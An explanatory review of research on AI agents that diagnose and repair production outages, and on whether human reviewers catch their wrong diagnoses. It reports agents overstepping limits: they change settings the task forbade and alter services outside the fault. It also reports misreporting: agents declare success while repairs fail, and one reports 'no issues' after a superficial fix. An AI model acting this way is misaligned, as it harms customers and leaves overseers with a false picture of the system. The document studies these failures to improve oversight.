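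*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test by checking whether repairs last. It ran 3,000 trials of ten combinations of model and program on 20 repair tasks. After the agent finished, customer traffic continued for three minutes. The test program then restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again, and checked for damaged data and forbidden changes. The best combination passed 64.3% of its trials.

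In 782 of the 1,948 failures, the agent's change was in place when it declared success but did not survive the restart or the next trigger. In 448, the agent had changed a setting the task did not allow it to touch, usually in a part of the system unrelated to the fault.

Agents made every change in the reference solution in 1,638 trials, but only 59% of those trials passed. Some agents declared success while a backlog was still draining. Others kept adjusting settings and broke something, for instance by correcting a limit on database connections and then raising it past its safe maximum. The pass rate was 39.2% at the lowest reasoning setting and 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the cost more than doubled.

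In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison between using an agent and doing nothing. They injected about 60 faults in an hour into live test applications, so that an agent usually faced about six at once, and measured how many customer requests failed or were slow. They then repeated the same schedule of faults with nobody intervening. In 7 of the 19 configurations, customers were worse off with the agent than without it. Compared with doing nothing, the worst configuration increased disruption by 50.5% and the best reduced it by 22.6%.

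Small differences in these figures may mean little, because one method seems to have changed nothing and its runs still came out 1.4% and 7.2% better than inaction. Two of the seven harmful configurations were within a few points of zero, but the other five made things worse by 11% or more, including one that used fixed rules without a language model. No configuration repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. The schedule was deliberately harsh and the models were fairly cheap, so this is closer to a stress test than to ordinary on-call work.

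*SRE-Marathon* also counted the agent's changes to services outside the area affected by the fault. These made up 0% to 34.9% of all changes, depending on the configuration. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026), the system recovered in 64% of trials when a language model acted directly, but 25.6% of previously healthy services got worse. When a program first tried each action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, recovery rose to 87.4% and the share of healthy services that got worse fell to 5.2%. The sandbox added about eight seconds per action.

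A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a good repair. Fu and colleagues cite the R2Act benchmark, in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. They also cite DBA-Bench, where human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the failures, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%.

### Two systems out of 22 could change anything

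The audit by Zhao and colleagues shows that researchers have rarely tested write access. Of the 22 systems based on language models it covered, 14 only advise and 6 investigate with read-only access. The other two, STRATUS and Nissist, can change a service. Nissist follows troubleshooting guides, carries out the steps its software supports and hands the rest to an engineer.

Neither Nissist nor STRATUS has been tested in a controlled comparison in production that measured both recovery and side effects. The evidence for Nissist is a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, and for STRATUS it is benchmark scores. Twelve of the 22 systems have evidence from deployments or user studies, but most of it concerns advice or investigation.

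In the wider literature, Zhao and colleagues found one system with such a comparison. Narya, which predates these agents, predicts failures and acts early to protect virtual machines. Its developers measured the outcomes in production over 15 months, which was feasible because Narya chooses from a small set of actions under narrow safety conditions. An agent that can run almost any command is much harder to test this way because the test exposes real customers to its mistakes. The audit covers published research up to August 2026, so vendors may have private results it could not include.

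### When an uncertain diagnosis is good enough

Someone who waits for certainty during an outage may wait too long. Let p be the probability that the diagnosis is right, B the benefit of acting on it if it is right, and H the harm of acting if it is wrong. If doing nothing counts as zero, acting gains pB − (1 − p)H on average. That is positive when

p > H / (B + H).

Suppose the payment service has stalled and the right repair would save 60 minutes of outage. An engineer suspects the new release and suggests rolling it back. If the release isn't the cause, the engineer reinstalls it and has lost five minutes. Someone else suspects corrupted storage and suggests deleting and rebuilding the storage volume. If the storage isn't corrupted, the deletion destroys the live database, and recovery might take three days, as it did at PocketOS. The table gives the threshold for each repair, using invented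 figures in minutes of outage.

| Action | B | H | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back the release | 60 | 5 | 7.7% |
| Delete the volume, with no copy | 60 | 4,320 | 98.6% |
| Delete the volume, with a copy that takes an hour to restore | 60 | 60 | 50% |

An engineer can justify the rollback on a weak suspicion, but almost no diagnosis made during an outage would justify the deletion. Making a copy before deleting anything helps the engineer more than a good deal of extra investigation would.

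These thresholds assume that a failed repair can be undone. In the sandbox experiment, rollbacks of failed repairs succeeded 55% of the time when the model acted directly and 90% when the sandbox had tested the rollback in advance. Suppose a wrong repair loses 5 minutes if the rollback works and 125 if it doesn't. At 90% reliability, the average loss is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 125 = 17 minutes, and the threshold is 22%. At 55%, the average loss is 59 minutes, and the threshold rises to about 50%.

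The engineer can also wait for more evidence. If a check always exposes a wrong diagnosis but prolongs the outage by C minutes, checking first gains pB − C minutes on average. When the engineer is 80% sure that the release caused the incident, rolling back at once gains 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 5 = 47 minutes, and checking first gains 48 − C. The check is therefore worth making only if it takes less than a minute. For the deletion at the same 80%, acting at once loses 816 minutes on average, so the engineer should accept a check that takes up to 48 minutes.

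Real checks miss some wrong diagnoses. Suppose a diagnosis has an 80% chance of being right before the check, and the check catches only 90% of wrong diagnoses. A diagnosis that passes is then right with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or 97.6%, which is still too low to justify deleting a volume that has no copy.

The rule depends on accurate inputs. An agent that wrongly believes a deletion will affect only a test system will set H near zero, and the rule will then approve the deletion. The right threshold also varies with the action and the state of the service. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) describes a system that adapts its decision to the circumstances, and reports 39% fewer mistaken repairs than with a fixed threshold.

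### Acting before anyone knows the cause

For a broad repair, p should be the probability that the action will work, which can be much higher than the probability of any single diagnosis. In the earlier example of a stalled shop, suppose again that the unlimited cache (probability 0.5) and the leaky library (0.3) both arrived with the new release. A rollback then has an 80% chance of working, although the most likely diagnosis has only a 50% chance of being right.

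The main argument for mitigating first and diagnosing later is that mitigation often doesn't require a diagnosis. Chen and colleagues point out that engineers can move work off a faulty machine without knowing which part has failed, and can often restart a program or revert a recent change without understanding the fault. Customers get their service back sooner, and the investigation can continue without the pressure of an outage. *SREGym* offers some support. Depending on the agent and on whether there was background noise, between 22% and 62% of repairs succeeded even though the agent's first diagnosis was wrong.

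The approach fails when the broad action doesn't address the cause. According to research that Tian and colleagues cite, bugs in code and configuration accounted for 39.5% of high-severity incidents at one large cloud service. A rollback can help with many of those, but there may be nothing to roll back when an outside supplier's service fails. An older version of a program may also be unable to read data written by the newer one. Moving traffic helps only if the destination has spare capacity and doesn't share the fault. A malformed request that is crashing the current servers, for example, will crash the new ones too.

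An overload can also sustain itself after its trigger is gone. One *SREGym* problem combines a setting that forces constant garbage collection with a cap on computing resources. A proper repair lifts the cap and restarts the programs. In one run, the agent noticed a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services, blamed a nonexistent network rule and never restarted anything. In problems of this type, no agent identified both the setting and the cap as causes, but some restored the service by correcting the setting and restarting the programs.

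Quick action can also destroy evidence. Restarting the payment service clears the memory that would show what filled it, and the engineers may then have to wait for the next failure to find out. Saving a copy of the memory first is usually worth a few more seconds of outage, or a longer delay if the fault is likely to return.

### What recovery does and does not prove

A service that recovers after a repair might have recovered anyway. In *SRE-Marathon*, the test program removes every fault within 4 to 12 minutes, whether or not the agent has repaired it. In one run, Claude Code identified the affected service, made two configuration changes that did nothing, and had a third change rejected. It made the correct rollback at minute 52, two minutes before the test program removed the fault. An agent that had made a useless change at minute 52 would have seen the same recovery and could easily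 have concluded that its change worked.

Tian and colleagues avoid this mistake because they know when each fault ended. Operators don't know this, but they can apply a repair to half of the servers and see whether only those recover.

The figures from *SREGym* allow a rough estimate of how much a successful repair says about the diagnosis. Without background noise, STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a correct first diagnosis in 61.5% of runs. Its repairs succeeded in 89.2% of those runs and in 61.5% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the diagnosis was right in

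0.615 × 0.892 / (0.615 × 0.892 + 0.385 × 0.615) ≈ 70%

of the runs where the repair worked. Success therefore raised the probability of a correct diagnosis by only about eight percentage points. (The agent may have found the right explanation later, while it was working on the repair, so its final understanding may have been better than this.)

A repair can also restore a service without fixing the cause of the failure. Cornacchia, Alabdulaal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Promise and Pain*, describe an agent investigating a service that had no running copies because its configuration file set the number to zero. The agent started one copy, the service worked again, and the agent reported no issues. But it had not changed the file, so the service would stop running again at the next deployment.

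How long to keep checking a repair depends on how fast the fault comes back. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, a service counted as healthy after three good readings ten seconds apart. The payment service would pass that test after a restart, even if its cache needed an hour to fill the memory again. *Incident-Arena* restarts the service as part of the test. This would expose the faulty configuration file but not the cache problem, because a restart empties the cache. For a slow leak, the engineer has to watch memory under normal traffic for at least as long as it took to fill the first time.

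Other harm goes undetected because the check doesn't measure it. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases in which an agent completes its task but also does damage, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. Because the task succeeded, the user has little reason to look for damage. The severity score in STRATUS counts alerts, violated agreements and unhealthy machines, so a repair that exposed private data, as happened at Meta, would not raise it. If the score weighted all three equally, a repair that cleared three alerts but disabled one healthy machine would count as an improvement.

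Agents can also cause harm when nothing needs repair. Cornacchia and colleagues gave agents a healthy application whose logs contained connection errors from start-up, because the database had started after the program that used it. The last line of the log showed that everything was now working. Some agents still tried to alter the cluster's naming service, which was unrelated to the errors, or to create an index in the database. The agents used older models, GPT-4o and o1, and newer ones may be less easily misled.

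### What undo cannot restore

The safety guarantee in STRATUS assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult when a change affects an application's own data or anything outside the system. For example, restoring the description of a deleted program starts a new copy, but anything the old copy held only in memory is lost.

Restoring a database from an older copy can erase newer data. If a shop takes 50 orders a minute and engineers restore its database from a copy made 20 minutes earlier, they lose 1,000 orders unless they can recover them from somewhere else. An agent that checks a repair for longer is more likely to catch one that doesn't last, but undoing the repair this way can then also erase the orders placed during the check.

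Undoing a repair doesn't reverse its effects outside the system. If a faulty repair charges customers twice, restoring the database removes the record of the second charge but doesn't return the money. It may also make refunds harder, because the shop no longer has a record of whom it owes. Engineers have to compensate for such effects with new actions, which can also go wrong. Some effects, such as someone having read private data, can't be undone at all.

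Undoing a repair also leaves behind the damage done by the original fault. In 507 of the failures in *Incident-Arena*, duplicate or inconsistent records created by the fault were still in the database at the end.

The lock in STRATUS controls only its own agents. Suppose an engineer reduces the number of retries while STRATUS is trying a repair on the same service. If the repair fails and STRATUS restores the description it saved earlier, it could also erase the engineer's change. The severity score might not reflect this until the retries build up again.

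## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

Because some repairs can't be undone, several companies have an engineer review an agent's diagnosis before any action is taken. This only helps if the engineer notices when the diagnosis is wrong. The team that runs the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, reviews diagnoses this way and published an account of it in August 2026.

### A diagnosis in under 14 minutes

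*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when answers from one of the language models that Kiro uses began to stall partway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and another program started an agent to investigate it. The agent measured the problem, classified it and tested rival explanations. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, it had posted a diagnosis with its evidence and a recommended next step.

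The on-call engineer read the diagnosis and replied with one sentence, which Somarouthu gives as "file the escalation" or "address the production bug". He writes that the agent had ruled out every competing hypothesis, but the diagnosis still named two possible causes, a production bug or a change in capacity. The engineer's judgement therefore mattered most where the agent's evidence did not identify a single cause.

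A week earlier, the agent had investigated an alarm that looked like a capacity shortage affecting a whole model. It matched each failed answer to the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two cells, which are separate groups of servers. It suspected that the cells had uneven quotas, checked this, and found a bug in a system the team depends on. At Anthropic, Claude had repeatedly and wrongly blamed capacity for a problem whose graph also looked like a capacity shortage.

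### What the safeguards catch

The agent's credentials for the team's AWS accounts are read-only, so it cannot change anything there, whatever it concludes. The engineer chooses how to respond. Read-only calls make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, and the team can require approval for the rest. These limits reduce what the agent can break, but an engineer can still do damage by following its advice, as happened at Amazon and Meta.

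The agent links each claim to the query that produced it, so an engineer can rerun the query to catch an invented or misreported figure. But a link doesn't guarantee that the evidence supports the claim. In *TriFleetRCA* (2026), an agent diagnosed a network fault correctly in all five runs but cited the wrong evidence each time. An engineer who followed its citations would have looked at the wrong part of the system.

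*Log-Insight* (2026) describes a tool that prints the raw figures behind each hint. Engineers who used the tool said they were willing to rely on it because they could check individual hints. In one report, a server's address appeared in 15.3% of error logs and in no logs of successful requests. Even these figures don't establish the cause, since the server might be faulty or might be handling all the requests from one faulty program.

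For ambiguous judgements, the Kiro system consults models from three providers and treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together in 0.8% of cases (0.2³). If the same evidence misleads all of them, that figure could be as high as 20%. The higher figure may be closer to the truth for hard cases. When Zhu and Peng removed the decisive facts from their records, nearly all of the five models they tested, which came from four companies, wrongly identified the same step as the cause.

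### A lesson store that accepted anything

When an engineer corrects the Kiro agent, the system stores the correction and adds it to every later session. After a new kind of incident, the agent can also draft a playbook, which engineers review before it joins a library of 107. Somarouthu admits that this loop has failed before, when the software that captures lessons accepted whatever text was pending.

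A wrong lesson can do more harm than a wrong diagnosis because it can affect every later investigation. An engineer reviewing one of those investigations might notice nothing odd, since the lesson shaped which queries the agent ran. The lesson is like the outdated wiki page at Amazon, except that the agent doesn't have to search for it.

Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a similar system, in which Claude responds first when the software that builds and tests the company's code fails. Claude automatically adds lessons to a file, which it reads at the start of each investigation. One entry corrects the mistake of an engineer who had trusted a configuration file before checking the metrics, so the lessons can also improve on human habits.

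In half of these incidents, Claude posts its first analysis within 14 minutes. Like Kiro's figure, this measures only speed. Anthropic concedes that Claude is not always right the first time, but doesn't publish how often it is wrong or how often the engineers notice.

### Few studies of engineers reviewing AI diagnoses

Nobody seems to have published an experiment measuring how well on-call engineers catch wrong diagnoses of outages. Researchers could show engineers a mixture of right and wrong diagnoses and count the wrong ones they accept. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) studies the explanations that language models write for operators. It assumes that a well-written but wrong explanation misleads the operator, but acknowledges that it has not tested this.

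The closest studies are small and mostly record opinions. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) injected ten faults into a test system and had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnose them. They then interviewed six on-call engineers about some of the agent's reports. All six used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but doubted the recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it". The agent had named the right cause in all ten cases, so the interviews don't show whether these engineers would have caught a wrong one.

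Two raters read the reports carefully and graded them against a list of criteria, and a practising on-call engineer settled their disagreements. The engineer also lowered at least four scores that both raters had put at the maximum. In one of those reports, the agent recommended searching Amazon's registry of program images for an image that came from a different registry. In another, it advised checking the connection to Vault, a store for passwords and keys, although none of its evidence involved Vault.

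In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026), six practitioners at Westermo, a network equipment maker, assessed AI reports on two real test failures. They valued the log entries in the reports even before deciding whether to believe the diagnosis. They also worried that a wrong report would keep influencing them after they had set it aside. One said that if the agent calls something normal, "then you might not even think about looking there".

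Some debugging experiments also come close to testing whether people catch a wrong AI diagnosis. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) deliberately included wrong root causes in three of its four scenarios, although the AI always named the right broad category of fault. Each participant saw only two scenarios with the AI's diagnosis, so the paper reports its results as rough estimates. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers who worked without AI did as well as or better than those with GPT-4o mini on most measures. The model's plausible suggestions sometimes led people to pursue fruitless approaches. GPT-4o mini is now old and weak, but a stronger model could be even more convincing when wrong.

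### A randomised trial with planted mistakes

The best controlled evidence comes from security work on suspicious emails, not outages. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported as phishing. In the study, 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 emails.

One group of 52 worked without AI. Another group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short justification for each email. Bono told them that the agent was right about 80% of the time when it called an email malicious and 95% of the time when it called one harmless. (A third group received the emails in the agent's order of priority but did not know an AI was involved.)

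The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added mistakes. For each one, he reversed the agent's verdict and attached a justification that did not obviously conflict with the email. Each analyst's set included one harmless email labelled malicious and one malicious email labelled harmless. The table gives the percentage of answers the analysts got wrong.

| Email and agent's verdict | With the agent | Without AI |
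|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly identified | 12 | 18 |
| Harmless, correctly identified | 14 | 35 |
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | 54 | 48 |
| Malicious, wrongly called harmless | 46 | 17 |

The agent made analysts almost three times as likely to miss an attack when it wrongly told them the email was safe. Wrongly flagging safe emails had no statistically significant effect, but this is only partly reassuring because about half of the analysts misjudged those emails even without AI.

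Bono concludes that there is little point in having analysts check the emails that the agent has cleared, but that depends on how much harm a missed attack would do. If the agent clears 1,000 emails and is right about 95% of them, 50 are malicious. At the rates in the trial, reviewers would catch 27 of those and wrongly flag 133 of the 950 harmless ones. A company might well accept 133 false alarms to stop 27 attacks.

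*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports, from interviews with 25 security staff, that their concern was moving from false alarms to attacks that go unnoticed because people rely too much on AI. The finding could matter for root-cause analysis too, since an agent that blames one component has usually ruled out several others. It also supports the Westermo practitioner's fear of the word "normal".

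Doctors sometimes give up a correct judgement too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the expert's estimate crossed a decision threshold to the AI's side. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38, or about 7% of all the assessments. The rate must have been higher when the AI was wrong and contradicted the expert, because the 560 also include cases where it was right or agreed. Time pressure did not change how often experts gave up a correct judgement, but it made the resulting estimates worse.

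### Evidence, confidence and the order of reading

Showing reviewers an explanation doesn't reliably help them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, notes that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but reduce overreliance when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. This is a good reason to link claims to queries, as the Kiro team does, even if some links point to the wrong evidence.

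Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance. But a reviewer who tells the AI what they suspect may get an answer that just confirms it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices debugged machine-learning code with two chatbots in turn, one of which tended to confirm what they believed. They brought misconceptions to both at similar rates and relied on both about equally, but more of their reliance on the confirming chatbot was misplaced. On-call engineers have more experience, but many steer an agent through an investigation in much the same way.

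A confidence figure might help the reviewer decide how much to check. It is calibrated if, for example, diagnoses given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In 2023, *PACE-LM* proposed using a language model to estimate confidence in root causes for this purpose. Self-reported confidence is still unreliable. Senja and colleagues dropped their agent's own figure because it varied between runs of the same scenario. They replaced it with a label based on the share of the agent's queries that succeeded and on how many other kinds of source, such as repair guides and past incidents, matched the alert.

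Under their rule, seven of the ten test cases qualify for "Very High" and three for "High". All three "High" diagnoses were fully correct, but two of the seven "Very High" ones were only partly correct. Ten cases are too few to show that the label is worthless, but it evidently measures something other than correctness. A successful query can still be the wrong one, and one case earned "Very High" with only two successful queries. Two of the engineers found the label useful, while three ignored it or considered it harmful because an early high rating could mislead a team.

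Even perfect calibration would not identify the cause of a particular incident. In the earlier example of a shop with stalled payments, the cache causes 50% of incidents and a leaky library causes 30%. An agent that sees only climbing memory could correctly report 62.5% confidence in the cache (0.5 / 0.8) every time. That is enough to justify an easy rollback, but neither the agent nor its reviewer can tell which incidents are among the 37.5% caused by the library.

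### The limits of review

A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary can catch contradictions and implausible claims. For example, Somarouthu writes that two cells produced 96.5% of the errors and that the rest had none. Both statements can be true only if the remaining 3.5% of errors could not be matched to any cell, and a careful reader can ask about this without access to any data.

The same reader cannot see the result of a query that the agent never ran. One engineer told Senja and colleagues about a real incident in which the agent correctly reported that a job had failed because its program image was missing. An AWS clean-up policy had deleted the image, but the agent had no access to the AWS records, and its report gave no sign of the gap. Summaries can also omit information the AI had, as the earlier study of AI-written summaries of security incidents found.

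An engineer who knows the system may still notice that a summary never mentions the database, but needs the telemetry to find out whether the database was involved. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records competing hypotheses, contradictions and remaining checks, which is meant to make such gaps easier to find. Before opening the report, reviewers could also list the causes they would want to exclude, then check whether the agent ran a query for each. This would take a minute or two, but nobody seems to have tested it on outages.

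A reviewer with access to all the telemetry can run queries that the original investigation skipped, and there is good evidence that a demanding reviewer can make up for those gaps. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) found that AI agents missed attacks mostly when they had not retrieved all the relevant evidence. When a model reviewed its own work in the same conversation, it sometimes added new errors. A separate AI reviewer with stricter demands for evidence helped cut the share of missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1%. But the benchmark contained the evidence needed to resolve each alert, which may not be true of real incidents.

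When two causes leave identical records, adding reviewers doesn't raise the accuracy ceiling. Reviewers need new evidence or knowledge from outside the telemetry to tell the causes apart. For the shop, that might be a copy of the payment service's memory or a colleague's remark that the new release didn't touch the library.

Engineers have a lot of outside knowledge that can help them judge a diagnosis. Palcuie rejected Claude's capacity explanation because he had seen lost caches before. An engineer interviewed for *ARGUS* went straight to the AWS console after reading that an image was missing. Such knowledge can also mislead. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack partly because they had recently dealt with several.

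A reviewer may also not need to know the exact cause. If one rollback would remove every remaining possible cause, the reviewer's time is better spent checking that the rollback is safe.

Another objection is that experiments exaggerate how easily AI misleads people. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that many studies used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker effects or none. This is a fair criticism of the field, but it doesn't refute Bono's trial, where professional analysts did realistic work and earned more for accuracy. They also earned more for speed, which put them under pressure similar to that on an engineer during an outage.

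### Should agents answer the alarm first?

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should respond to every alarm and page an engineer only when they can't work something out. He thinks most alarms need only someone who can read telemetry and decide that there is no emergency. Companies set their alert thresholds high to avoid waking people, so they ignore weak signals such as a 3% rise in the slowest response times. An agent could investigate all of these. When it finds a fault, it should write the repair, attach its evidence and ask an engineer to approve or reject it. Tane is building a company on this idea.

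He suggests that sceptics pick their noisiest alert, have an agent post its findings before any engineer looks, and count how often the engineers reach a different conclusion. After two weeks, this count would probably make the agent look better than it is, because the engineers would have read its answer first and any mistakes they shared with it would not be counted. It would be fairer to have the engineers write down their own conclusions before reading the agent's.

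Hochstein (2026) replied a day later on his blog, Surfing Complexity, in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He thinks agents will probably resolve many incidents, but he worries about a complex one that they try to resolve and can't. Engineers would join only after several failed repairs had made things worse, and they might have to fight agents that were still changing the system. If three repairs have failed and each may or may not have left changes behind, engineers have eight combinations (2³) to consider for every possible original cause.

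The incident Hochstein describes is a prediction, but parts of it have already happened. STRATUS repaired far fewer faults when each attempt kept the changes made by the previous one. AWS engineers had to switch off automatic failover to keep healthy servers in service. Tane also relies on the agent to recognise when a problem is beyond its ability, and several models in Zhu and Peng's tests almost never did so when the records were detailed.

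The disagreement is mostly about repair. An agent that investigates first with read-only access, like Kiro's, saves much of the time that Tane wants to save, and engineers still find the system as the fault left it. The six engineers in the *ARGUS* study preferred to start this way. They would later let the agent run approved commands, then make changes that can only restrict access, but none proposed full autonomy. If an agent already has write access, a company could require it to page an engineer after its first failed repair and list everything it changed.

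Tane's yes-or-no approval is harder to defend because an engineer who reads a proposed repair and its attached evidence sees only the data the agent queried. To catch an omitted query, someone has to go back to the telemetry, which is the work Tane's approach is meant to eliminate.

### Losing the skill to review

Reviewers need outside knowledge, and engineers get much of theirs by diagnosing incidents themselves. They may learn less when AI does the diagnosis, which Palcuie calls the learning problem and says he has not resolved. An experienced engineer who approves a rollback Claude suggested may learn little from its success. Junior engineers lose the easy incidents they used to practise on, so the first incident they face without help may be one the AI could not solve. Engineers who no longer get paged may also have less reason to fix the underlying fault.

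Nobody seems to have measured this among on-call engineers over time. The best hint comes from research on office work, which *Trusting the Tool* summarises. People with fluent AI assistance felt they understood a great deal but learned the least.

AI reports can also teach engineers about systems they don't know. An engineer who had been at the company for three months told Senja and colleagues that one report explained an unfamiliar messaging system well enough to make the fault and the next step clear. Engineers in the study estimated that such reports saved 20 to 30 minutes on unfamiliar systems and two to five minutes on routine problems. The engineers who gain the most from a diagnosis are therefore often the least able to tell when it is wrong.

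A team could keep its engineers in practice by having them diagnose some past incidents from the telemetry before reading the agent's report. This wouldn't keep customers waiting, and the team would also learn how often its engineers and the agent disagree.
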